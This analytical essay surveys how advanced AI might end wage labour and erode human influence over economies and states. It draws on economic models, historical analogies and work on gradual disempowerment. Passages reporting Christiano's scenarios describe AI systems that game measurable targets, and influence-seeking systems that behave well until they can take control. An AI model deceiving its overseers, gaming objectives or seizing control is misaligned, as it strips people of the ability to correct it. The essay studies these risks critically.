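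Mass education depends only partly on the demand for human work. Parents and governments pay for long schooling partly because educated workers earn more. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that many states first built primary schools to teach children obedience, often after internal conflict. Exams that sort teenagers for jobs would probably disappear with the labour market, but schools could survive to teach obedience or the enjoyment of music.

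Democracy is the most debatable example of a social form that depends on human work. In April 1893 the Belgian parliament rejected votes for all men. Workers answered with a general strike, and within about a week parliament gave every man a vote, though richer and better-educated men got extra ones. If machines had been running the mines and mills, the strike would have cost the owners very little. But most pensioners do no paid work, and hardly anyone proposes taking away their votes. So people may not need their labour to keep the vote, even if they needed it to win it.

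### When automation raises wages, and when it stops

I. J. Good expected in 1962 that machines would put people out of work, but he did not ask what would happen to wages in the meantime. Korinek and Suh (2024) try to answer that question in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can perform every task humans can.

They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a frontier, which moves up as computing improves. The tasks complement one another, as walls and roofs do in a house, so doing more of one is of little use without the others.

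One of their examples has ten units of capital (such as machines and buildings) for each worker, and the tasks are strong complements. Their equation then gives the following figures, with the wage before any automation set at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
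| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first. Machines do their share of the tasks cheaply, and employers pay well for the tasks left to people because those tasks limit total output. But workers also have to crowd into fewer tasks. Once about 83 per cent of tasks are automated, the crowding outweighs the gain in productivity and wages start to fall. At 91 per cent, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need. Some of them do work that machines also do, so a worker earns the same as one unit of machinery. Output never falls, so the collapse in wages would not look like a recession.

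The table assumes a fixed stock of machines, but owners would build more, which would make workers scarce again and raise wages. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. With the numbers they use, their formula has wages growing by 2 per cent a year in the long run if machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Wage growth is fastest at a rate of 9 per cent. Above 18 per cent, investment can't keep up and wages collapse, even though some tasks always remain for people. Korinek also writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that fast enough automation can lower wages even if full automation never comes.

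If human abilities have an upper limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages then collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this over 5 years and over 20, the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the five-year simulation, wages collapse after about three years. They also simulate a sudden burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse in this case too, but recover from about the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make workers scarce by comparison. Abolishing wage-based institutions in the fourth year of such a burst would therefore be premature.

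Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when there are always tasks that only people can do. If machines can also do research, output becomes infinite at a definite date, and so do wages in the production of goods. A literal singularity in this growth model would therefore be good for wages, although Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to limit growth at some point.

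In one economic simulation, which is not a forecast, full automation makes the economy grow by 18 per cent a year. In the basic model, everyone has a job and the same skills. When skills differ, a shrinking group of very able workers earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine would cost for the same work.

### The 50-cent hour

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which AGI has arrived and computing keeps growing. (He discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.) He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which can stay at a fixed amount without limiting growth. He suggests energy, food, logistics and science as bottlenecks, and the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as supplementary.

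Suppose machines do everything except repair the electricity grid. Computing power grows tenfold, but the number of repair crews doesn't. Growth then stops when the crews can't maintain any more of the grid, and the most valuable use for a spare computer is to repair it. Someone will therefore use computers for repairs, even if the first robots are clumsy and expensive. By this reasoning, machines eventually do all bottleneck work, at least in part. A person who does the same work is still useful, but is worth only as much as the computing power they free for other uses.

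If a machine can do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 cents of computing, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than 50 cents for that hour, however well she does it. If her country has a legal minimum wage of ten dollars, nobody will hire her to do it. But if she can also mend roofs, and a robot costs 12 dollars an hour to do that, she can earn up to 12 dollars an hour. Her maximum wage depends on which of her skills takes the most computing to automate. It also rises and falls with the price of computing. If scientists start bidding for the same chips and the price quadruples, she can charge up to two dollars an hour for bookkeeping.

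The cap also applies to supplementary work. Restrepo argues that people still do some of it only because so many are available that they are paid less than a machine would cost. If their pay rose above that cost, someone would automate the work.

The exception is work for which buyers want a human. A couple who hire a singer for their wedding may not accept a loudspeaker at any price, so the cost of computing does not limit her fee. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing, but society would eventually give up nearly all the output that full automation could have produced. Restrepo is more doubtful that buyers will want a human. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available and never tires, and asks whether anyone would really insist on a person. Many people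 probably would, but they might not insist on a human bookkeeper.

On his assumptions, labour's share of income falls towards zero. He values human work by the computing needed to replace it, and assumes a human brain is equivalent to roughly 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. Eight billion brains then come to at most about 10^28. He puts present computing capacity at 10^21, still far below that of all those brains, but cites an estimate that it could reach 10^54. People would then supply about one part in 10^26 of the total. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe this as growth that no longer depends on human labour.

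Yet he also proves that workers as a group end up earning more than before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He supposes that some workers move to a zone without AGI and produce things in the old way. They could earn their old wages there, so they won't accept less outside. But the proof compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy where computers do no work. In the table above, the wage after the collapse is 1, the same as before any automation. The two results are therefore compatible, though someone who relied on a wage of 6.7 would still be much worse off. The proof also requires that computing and skill are the only scarce inputs, so it doesn't cover a case where workers in the no-AGI zone must bid against data centres for farmland.

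### Horses

The economist Wassily Leontief had made a cruder version of this argument. His *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) compared workers to the farm horses that tractors had replaced. In a 1983 chapter reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he added that farmers could have delayed the switch to tractors by cutting the horses' oats, but not for long, because tractors kept improving and horses need a minimum amount of food. Lower wages would likewise only delay the replacement of workers.

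His forecast has not come true yet. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 and has mostly been far lower since. But horses also stayed in demand for a long time as technology improved. The forum post *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives several examples from Britain. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, yet demand for horses held up because people shipped so much more. After the railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one within three years. But passengers and goods still had to get to the station, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Later, an engine arrived that could do nearly everything a horse could, and by 1960 the American horse population had fallen by 85 per cent.

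Many economists reply that comparative advantage guarantees work for everyone. Even if machines are better at everything, it is most profitable to use them where their advantage is greatest, which leaves the rest for people. The same post shows that this did not save horses, because comparative advantage determines which job a horse should do, but not whether that job covers the cost of its keep. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or carry 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or carry 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor for a fifth of a day, long enough to carry 10 ton-miles of freight. If keeping the horse for a day costs more than the profit on that freight, the farmer gets rid of it.

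The economist Brian Albrecht raises a different objection in *You are not a horse*. Demand for human labour can fall to zero only if no spending pays for human work anywhere in the supply chain, including cleaning the factory. He is right that people who compare workers to horses rarely notice how demanding this condition is. But wages can become too low to live on long before demand reaches zero. In Korinek and Suh's model, they collapse while everybody is still working.

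Leontief himself supplied the best objection in 1979, when he wrote that "human beings are not horses", because people can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He wrote in 1983 that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress could have kept 20 million of them at pasture and charged it to the defence budget. In passages from *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that DeLong (2015) quotes in *Must-Read*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people can also own capital. A household with enough shares in the machines does not need a wage. They concede that ownership has always been very uneven.

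Both replies accept that wage labour might end, and name other social forms, the vote and private property, that could then provide for people. Leontief wanted shorter hours, with income from outside the market to make up the lost pay. He thought that raising hourly wages instead would only make employers buy machines sooner. He expected economic, social and even cultural institutions to change as radically as they had in the industrial revolution, and hoped schools would put more effort into developing taste.

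### Marx's notebook

Karl Marx described how an economic order could use up what it depends on. The passage, which later readers named the "Fragment on Machines", is in notebooks he wrote in 1857–58 and never published, now called the *Grundrisse*.

Marx held that a thing's *exchange value*, or what it will fetch in trade, depends on the labour time it takes to make. Suppose a workshop needs 1,000 hours to make 1,000 shirts. Each shirt takes an hour of work, so paying people by the hour is a reasonable way to share out the shirts. Competition then drives the owner to replace labour with machines. Eventually a factory makes a million shirts with ten hours of supervision. The number of shirts now depends on science and machinery, and almost not at all on the hours people work. Marx wrote that the worker comes to stand beside the production process as its "watchman and regulator".

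Marx argued that once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, labour time can no longer measure wealth, and "production based on exchange value breaks down". In his account, nobody has to overthrow this system, because capital undermines itself by continually reducing the labour time that serves as its measure of wealth. He expected this to free people's time for art and science.

Most economists reject the premise that labour time determines value. A factory without workers could still sell its shirts at a price that reflected the cost of cotton, land and electricity. In Restrepo's model, markets still work well when computing power replaces labour as the central resource. Some Marxists also doubt the Fragment's reasoning. Michael Heinrich argues that Marx had given it up by the time he wrote *Capital*, where reducing the labour in each shirt doesn't threaten capitalism and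 is one of the ways capitalists make profits.

Wages get people to work and give most families their share of what the economy produces. If ten hours of paid work could produce a million shirts, wages could no longer distribute income in this way. Trade and private property would remain, and property would matter more than it does now.

The Marxist journal Insurgent Notes published a hostile reading of Kurzweil's singularity, describing it as an ideology that leaves the class order in place. On this account, the singularity promises technical cures for problems that come from who owns what, and the cures (longer life, better brains) would go to the few who could pay. Nor do machines develop by themselves on this account. Owners adopt them when they cost less than workers, as they did with the power loom. The technology that was supposed to make capitalism obsolete would therefore arrive as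 capitalist property and bring better means of surveillance.

Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, regards the development of general AI, and the story of the singularity that justifies it, as a way for corporations to become the highest authority in society. Executives would keep their wealth and rank, ideally for ever, while states would lose the power to tax or regulate them. He asks who chose this future and who would be allowed to share in the promised immortality. In his account, machines would make the hierarchy of the economic order permanent rather than dissolve that order, as they do in the Fragment.

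As evidence, he cites floating settlements beyond any state's waters and barges that Google had built, but Google had dropped the barges years before he wrote. His stronger argument is that the firms working on general AI already run the phones and platforms that people need for ordinary life. He partly sees a difficulty with his view when he says, following Joshua Barkan, that corporations and states depend on each other for their legitimacy. A corporation exists because states recognise it in law and their courts enforce its contracts. If states lost their authority, the corporation would have to provide its own police, which would make it more like a government.

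So Davis also predicts the end of a social form, but a different one from the one Marx predicts. They disagree about who will own the machines afterwards, and the economics of wages cannot settle that question.

### States that can live without their citizens

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply a similar worry to governments in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. Modern states build schools, roads and hospitals partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI produced most of the wealth, a government could collect its revenue from a few companies. Governments and companies would both lose a selfish reason to invest in people. The title comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with bad governments and poor citizens.

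Equatorial Guinea is an example. Oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa per head from the late 1990s. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that in some of the boom years the government had spent only a few per cent of its budget on health and education, and far more on large construction projects. The oil needed foreign engineers and hardly any local workers, so the ruling family lost little if people were ill or could not read.

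The wider evidence is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), found that since about 1980 dictatorships with oil have been less likely to become democracies than those without. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource income to make governments more authoritarian. Bad government may also make a country depend on oil, by deterring investment in anything else.

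Norway, the usual counterexample, is weak evidence about a state that doesn't need most adults to work. It has saved its oil income in a public fund worth more than 300,000 dollars for each inhabitant, but it was a democracy with strong unions long before it found oil, and it still needs most adults to work.

The small Gulf monarchies are a better test. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work. The rulers could manage without much of their citizens' labour, yet they provide citizens with free schooling, health care and well-paid public jobs. This counts against the prediction that rulers will neglect people whose work they don't need. But citizens have very little say in government, which supports the worry that such people will lose power. Foreign workers are treated worse than citizens even though the state depends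 on their labour. Being needed is evidently not enough to secure decent treatment, and belonging to the right group can matter more.

Alaska shows how such an arrangement can weaken inside a democracy. Since 1982 it has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and later dividends have depended on a political fight each year. Wage earners can refuse to work when an employer cuts their pay. Alaskans could vote, but they did no work in exchange for the dividend, so they had none to withhold when it was cut.

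Oil is an imperfect guide to AI. Even a ruler with oil needs soldiers, who have families, but AI might remove that dependence too. On the other hand, AI companies currently earn their money from customers, most of whom earn wages, so they have a stake in widespread income, unlike an oil exporter whose buyers are abroad.

### Two pictures of what might come next

Writers who predict the end of wage labour seldom describe in detail what would replace it. Hanson did in *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds AI by other means. He calls the copies "ems". An em that is good at its job can be copied a million times within hours, so competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running the hardware. Most ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, work nearly all the time, and live in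 a few very dense cities. Many run about a thousand times faster than a human. The economy doubles every month or so.

In this world, ems work for wages and have bosses and rents to pay, while biological people no longer do wage labour and live off their investments, like pensioners. If savings double every month, someone who spends 2,000 dollars a month can live indefinitely on savings of 2,000 dollars, because the balance grows to 4,000 and half of it pays the next month's bills. Someone with no savings depends on charity or on insurance bought in advance. Hanson thinks ems would mostly respect human property because they would rely on the same laws to protect their own. People today rarely rob retired people as a class for similar reasons.

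Language models have made his starting point look less likely, because AI is advancing without scanning brains. But the economics applies to any worker that others can copy cheaply, and is much the same as Restrepo's. The book is useful mainly because it shows how much depends on what people own when their wages disappear.

Sam Altman describes a milder transition in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expects whole classes of jobs to vanish, but also expects the world to get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He doubts that people will adopt a new social contract all at once, but thinks small changes will add up to something big over a few decades. He adds that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs, and supposes that we would think the same of future jobs.

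Altman runs a company that profits if people find this reassuring, though that doesn't make him wrong. British social insurance did come about gradually, but it took until 1911, several generations after the factories, and the people who fought for it could strike. A more specific problem is his prediction, in the same essay, that the cost of intelligence will fall close to the cost of electricity. He says that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, a task that took a hundred such queries would need less than half a cent of electricity. If Restrepo is right about what caps wages, the bookkeeper's pay would soon fall below 50 cents, and a social contract that changed gradually would have to replace an income that was disappearing fast.

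### What the labour market shows in 2026

The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study at Stanford, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen find that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. They also find no widespread displacement. Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff.

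This is what one would expect if machines took over the simplest tasks first, and Drago and Laine predicted that firms would automate from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards. But it could partly have other causes, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom, which was strongest in software. A trade that stops taking apprentices can also still be adjusting in an ordinary way. The coachmen between Liverpool and Manchester lost their route while the number of horses in transport kept rising.

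The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year before. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

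Software suggests one reason. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Writing code was evidently not the only bottleneck, since someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. As long as those tasks need people, cheaper code can make the people who do them more valuable, as in the upper rows of Korinek and Suh's table.

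The large gains have gone to the sellers of computing. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to late July, more than twice as much as a year earlier. That fits Restrepo's prediction that income will move towards whoever owns computing power, but it fits an ordinary shortage equally well. Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn exceptional returns only until investors have built enough of it.

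These figures show ordinary adjustment, though it has been unusually hard on beginners. They cannot rule out a later end to wage labour, because in the model wages are near their highest just before they fall. The warning sign would be total pay falling while output kept rising. In the table, as automation rises from 83 to 88 per cent, output grows by about a quarter and the wage halves. A finance ministry would see such a fall in its payroll-tax receipts within months, and no large economy has reported anything like it.

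## Can institutional change itself be the catastrophe?

People could lose influence over institutions much less visibly than they would lose wages, because the institutions might keep working and even improve by the usual measures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any machine trying to seize power, and that it could end in an existential catastrophe. If this is right, the catastrophe would happen through the end of existing social forms.

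### Institutions that stop needing people

Institutions serve people partly because people make them do so, for example by voting a government out or boycotting a company. Institutions also serve people because they need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this reason matters more. It is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income is paid for work. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because drinkers can pay for it, and most drinkers can pay because someone wants their labour. If machines did the work, firms would have less reason to produce what people want. Firms would also let machines choose suppliers and investments, because a firm that had a person check every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Students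 and employers might stop investing in skills they expected machines to acquire, which would make people less useful even before the machines arrived.

The argument about culture is less familiar. An ideology can do its followers great harm, but if it ruins or kills them, eventually no one is left to spread it. AI systems can write, recommend and read, so a harmful idea might flourish without human followers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak because Sydney spread mainly by entertaining people, who were still choosing what to pass on.

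States depend on people to pay taxes and carry out orders. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. A government with automated police and soldiers would not face the risk of such a refusal. If machines also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need a machine to find out what the rules were.

### Why one system might not rescue another

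Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the economy fails people, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money only moves the problem to the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation, but once they depend on its payments, it has leverage over them. The state also gains leverage if it protects people from manipulative AI content, because it then controls much of what they hear. And giving voters more direct power to restrain the state also gives that power to anyone who can manipulate voters.

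The paper also cites the tobacco industry, which used its profits for decades to influence legislators and public opinion. The industry eventually lost, and smoking among American adults fell from over 40 per cent in 1965 to below 12 per cent after doctors, courts and legislatures turned against it. The example shows that one corrupted system can weaken the others for a long time, but that they can recover while people still run them.

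Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable while their share of the economy and their say in it shrink. Suppose people begin with all the income, and their income then grows by 2 per cent a year while total output grows by 20 per cent. After thirty years they earn 1.8 times as much, but their share has fallen below 1 per cent.

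In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet even their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to this if machines bid for the same land and energy as people. Suppose the price of land rises as fast as output, and a household initially spends 5 per cent of its income on the land that houses and feeds it. After about 18 years, the same land would cost its whole income, and the household would be starving even though the economy was richer than ever before.

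Owning shares might not be enough protection. The paper cites Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy held a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Most aristocrats stayed rich, though, so hardly anyone would call their relative loss of power a catastrophe.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a simpler path, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to survive. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to come late in the process, by meeting people's needs. That advice is sensible but depends on the state still being willing to help.

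### A whimper, a bang and a storm

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) had already described a gradual failure in a two-part story. It rejects the usual picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise.

In the scenario Paul Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, so a system trained to reduce that count might learn to discourage reporting. Schools, companies and governments hit their targets while the things they wanted get worse, and people gradually lose the ability to tell the difference.

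In the "going out with a bang" scenario, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, much as natural selection produces organisms that spread. These systems behave well as long as doing so helps them gain influence. When it no longer does, people discover that they have handed over too much control to resist them.

Christiano described what happens if engineers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every system followed its instructions perfectly, because of who gives the instructions and what competition rewards.

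In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers imagined humans peacefully becoming irrelevant, when machines would end up controlling the armies. Christiano agreed that he had understated the ending. He thought a robot takeover might happen about a year after people lost control, but he had focused on the earlier period because people could still do something then.

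Shulman also doubted that a partial loss of control could last. He argued that people will use AI systems that mostly do what they want to repair the damage and build better systems, but that if people can no longer reverse what has happened, they will soon lose nearly everything else. This is a serious objection to the idea of a long, slow decline, because it implies that one moment is decisive even when the approach to it is gradual. Shulman did allow that the outcome could vary by country, with machines taking over the United States and China while Japan stays under human control.

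The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects institutions to break down rather than drift. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks, such as a superintelligence that abruptly destroys humanity, from *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personal propaganda have made public argument almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Nobody trusts anybody's account of what happened, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

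Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Although the pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, it gives little reason to think they are permanent. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and passed its pre-pandemic level the next year, partly because connected countries could share vaccines and supplies.

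The institutions in Kasirzadeh's scenario are worn out because they have lost the trust and stability they depended on, while those in *Gradual Disempowerment* may work better than ever, but no longer for people. The second outcome would be harder to notice than the blackouts and riots of the first, because rising output and falling crime look like success.

### When does replacement count as a loss?

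Some people would welcome machine successors. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit its culture but not its genes. He thought people should give them every advantage and eventually step aside. In the meantime, he expected people to live comfortably, with governments taxing robot companies to fund pensions and lowering the retirement age until almost everyone had retired.

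Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that succession will come whether or not people want it. He says nobody can stop it because nobody can decide for humanity as a whole. Researchers will discover how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, he argues, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He thinks people can still choose whether to see these beings as offspring to be proud of or strangers to fear.

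Even if Sutton's argument is sound, it shows only that succession is inevitable, which does not make it good any more than it makes death good. Moravec does offer a reason to approve of succession, but it depends on what the successors are like. Bostrom has imagined a technologically advanced civilisation with nobody conscious left to enjoy it, which he calls a "Disneyland with no children". If the machines feel nothing, they are not humanity's descendants in the sense that matters to a parent, and nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a machine feels anything.

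Others hold that permanently losing control would be a disaster even if it happened smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues say that people would lose the power to direct resources towards ends they choose, even if living standards never fell. They compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. This comparison doesn't fit the more comfortable versions of the outcome, because farmers kill cattle. A better one, also in their paper, is with many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the states that govern them.

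The strongest reason for keeping control is the one Bostrom gave, that people may need to correct their mistakes.

One can judge a transition without first settling what machines feel, by checking what people are still able to do:

- *Can they reverse the decision?* Christiano explained the difficulty to AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk. Once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have nobody else to do it, and the employees could stop them from changing course. A hospital could test itself by switching a system off for a week.
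- *Can they meet their needs?* Income counts for less here if it depends on the goodwill of whoever pays it.
- *Can they change the rules?* A recent vote, strike or court case that forced a powerful institution to do something it disliked would be good evidence. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking how complicated legislation has become, since people cannot easily change laws they don't understand.

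Applied to cases from history and to the two degrees of disempowerment, the tests give these results:

| Case | Reverse the decision | Meet needs | Change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| British travellers after the turnpike trusts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hand-loom weavers in 1826 | No | Barely | Hardly at all |
| Relative disempowerment | No | Yes | No |
| Absolute disempowerment | No | No | No |

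The weavers did nearly as badly as people would in the worst case. But other people in Britain could still change the rules, and Parliament passed a Factory Act seven years later. In either kind of disempowerment, no group of people could still do that. Moravec's pensioners would pass only the test on needs, and only while the robot companies kept paying taxes.

### Would people really sit still?

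In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks that these scenarios underestimate the people in them. He credits Kulveit and Kasirzadeh with bringing the economy, politics and culture into the study of AI risk, but argues that they still assume that technology drives history and that society is passively changed by it.

His first complaint is that both scenarios contain only positive feedback, which amplifies a change. Economic losses cause political ones, which cause further economic losses. The scenarios leave out negative feedback, which dampens a change, as a thermostat does when a room gets too hot. In real societies, harm often provokes a reaction that reduces it.

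Jedlička traces this omission to systems theory, which describes how the parts of a society affect one another. Sociologists have long criticised the theory for neglecting conflict. Jedlička expects conflict, and there are precedents: English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than farm labourers could. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or their independence to it.

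Such revolts have had mixed results. The textile workers lost after the British government made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812 and sent thousands of soldiers against them. The labourers did better. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

He also says the scenarios leave out how people interpret events. People respond to a situation as they understand it, and their understanding may be wrong. When a company blames AI for layoffs, the political effect depends on whom the public holds responsible, even if the real cause was bad management. Printing had enormous consequences in Europe partly because religious reformers saw what they could do with it.

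Institutions would make the results differ from place to place. Britain settled a dispute over railway track width with an Act of Parliament in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. Early decisions about AI, such as whether companies publish their models for anyone to run, could be just as hard to undo. The European Union, China and the United States are already making different decisions, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". But a decision that is hard to undo could also make disempowerment last.

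Finally, people may love or rebel against machines that act as carers. He describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. But psychologists have also found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often fight to get it back.

### A break caused by expectation

Jedlička develops his idea of a *social singularity* from these mechanisms. It is a break in society that comes from expecting a technological singularity, and it can happen before the technological one does. For a response to count, it has to become powerful enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed, so protests and delays to regulation are not enough.

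The idea builds on the sociologist Robert Merton's *self-fulfilling prophecy*. If depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prophecy can also defeat itself. If the radio forecasts a traffic jam on one road, so many drivers may take another road that the jam never forms. Predictions of a singularity could defeat themselves by frightening people into preventing it, or people could ignore the warnings and the singularity could arrive anyway.

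Jedlička does not think anyone can predict when a social singularity will come. He cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose best-known example explains why. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot without any encouragement, one will riot if one other person does, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins in, and soon everybody is rioting. But if the person who needed one other is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person riots alone, even though a survey would show almost no difference between the two crowds.

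He concedes that a government that crushed a revolt might end up stronger for decades, and that events could follow the path of gradual disempowerment for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also concedes that although societies have escaped many technological traps, nothing guarantees that they will escape one set by minds better than their own. He says that his framework is not a complete predictive model, and this is its main weakness. It allows for acceleration, restraint, revolution and counter-revolution, so few outcomes would count against it.

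Expectations can also speed up AI development. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political theorists Fisher and Severini divide writers on AI into "transformationalists", who expect it to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who don't. Weak transformationalists such as Bostrom consider the change likely, while strong ones such as Kurzweil consider it certain. Vinge said in 1983 that he was more certain that a singularity would happen than how it would happen.

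Fisher and Severini argue that to be certain a singularity will happen, one must be sure that machines can be intelligent, that people could recognise this, that the long-run pattern of history will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They call this closer to faith than to science. Their criticism is fair against the claim that a singularity is certain, but it does little to weaken the claim that one has a decent chance of happening.

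They then point out that the belief that general AI is inevitable reinforces itself. Companies and governments that think somebody will build it whatever happens will race to be first. If general AI does become inevitable, they write, that will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

A small calculation shows when this happens. Suppose two companies could each build a dangerous system. Each values the outcome at 10 if neither builds it, 8 if it alone does, 4 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. A company that puts the chance of its rival building at *p* can expect 8 − 4*p* from building and 10 − 10*p* from waiting, so building is better once *p* is above one third. Although both companies would prefer that neither build, both will build if each puts the chance above one third, and both will wait if each puts it below. But if building alone were worth 12, each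 would build whatever it believed about the other, and talk of inevitability would make no difference.

### What a defender can answer

Someone who takes gradual disempowerment seriously can accept most of Jedlička's sociology. He criticizes the idea of a smooth decline, but the argument requires only that humans end up disempowered. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk is a zigzag, which she explains as local recoveries within an overall trend. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, after which governments increase it, and a footnote mentions negative feedback that eventually becomes too weak to contain the damage. Her scenario therefore does include some resistance, though it never succeeds.

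A better reply is that people have most reason to revolt after machines have taken their work, when a strike would disrupt the economy least. Suppose discontent is proportional to *a*, the share of work that machines do, and people's power to disrupt the economy is proportional to the rest, 1 − *a*. The pressure they can apply is then *a*(1 − *a*). It is 0.09 when machines do a tenth of the work, peaks at 0.25 when they do half, and falls back to 0.09 when they do nine tenths. People who wait until the harm is undeniable may therefore miss their best chance to resist. Votes and court rulings do not lose their force in this way, provided officials still obey them.

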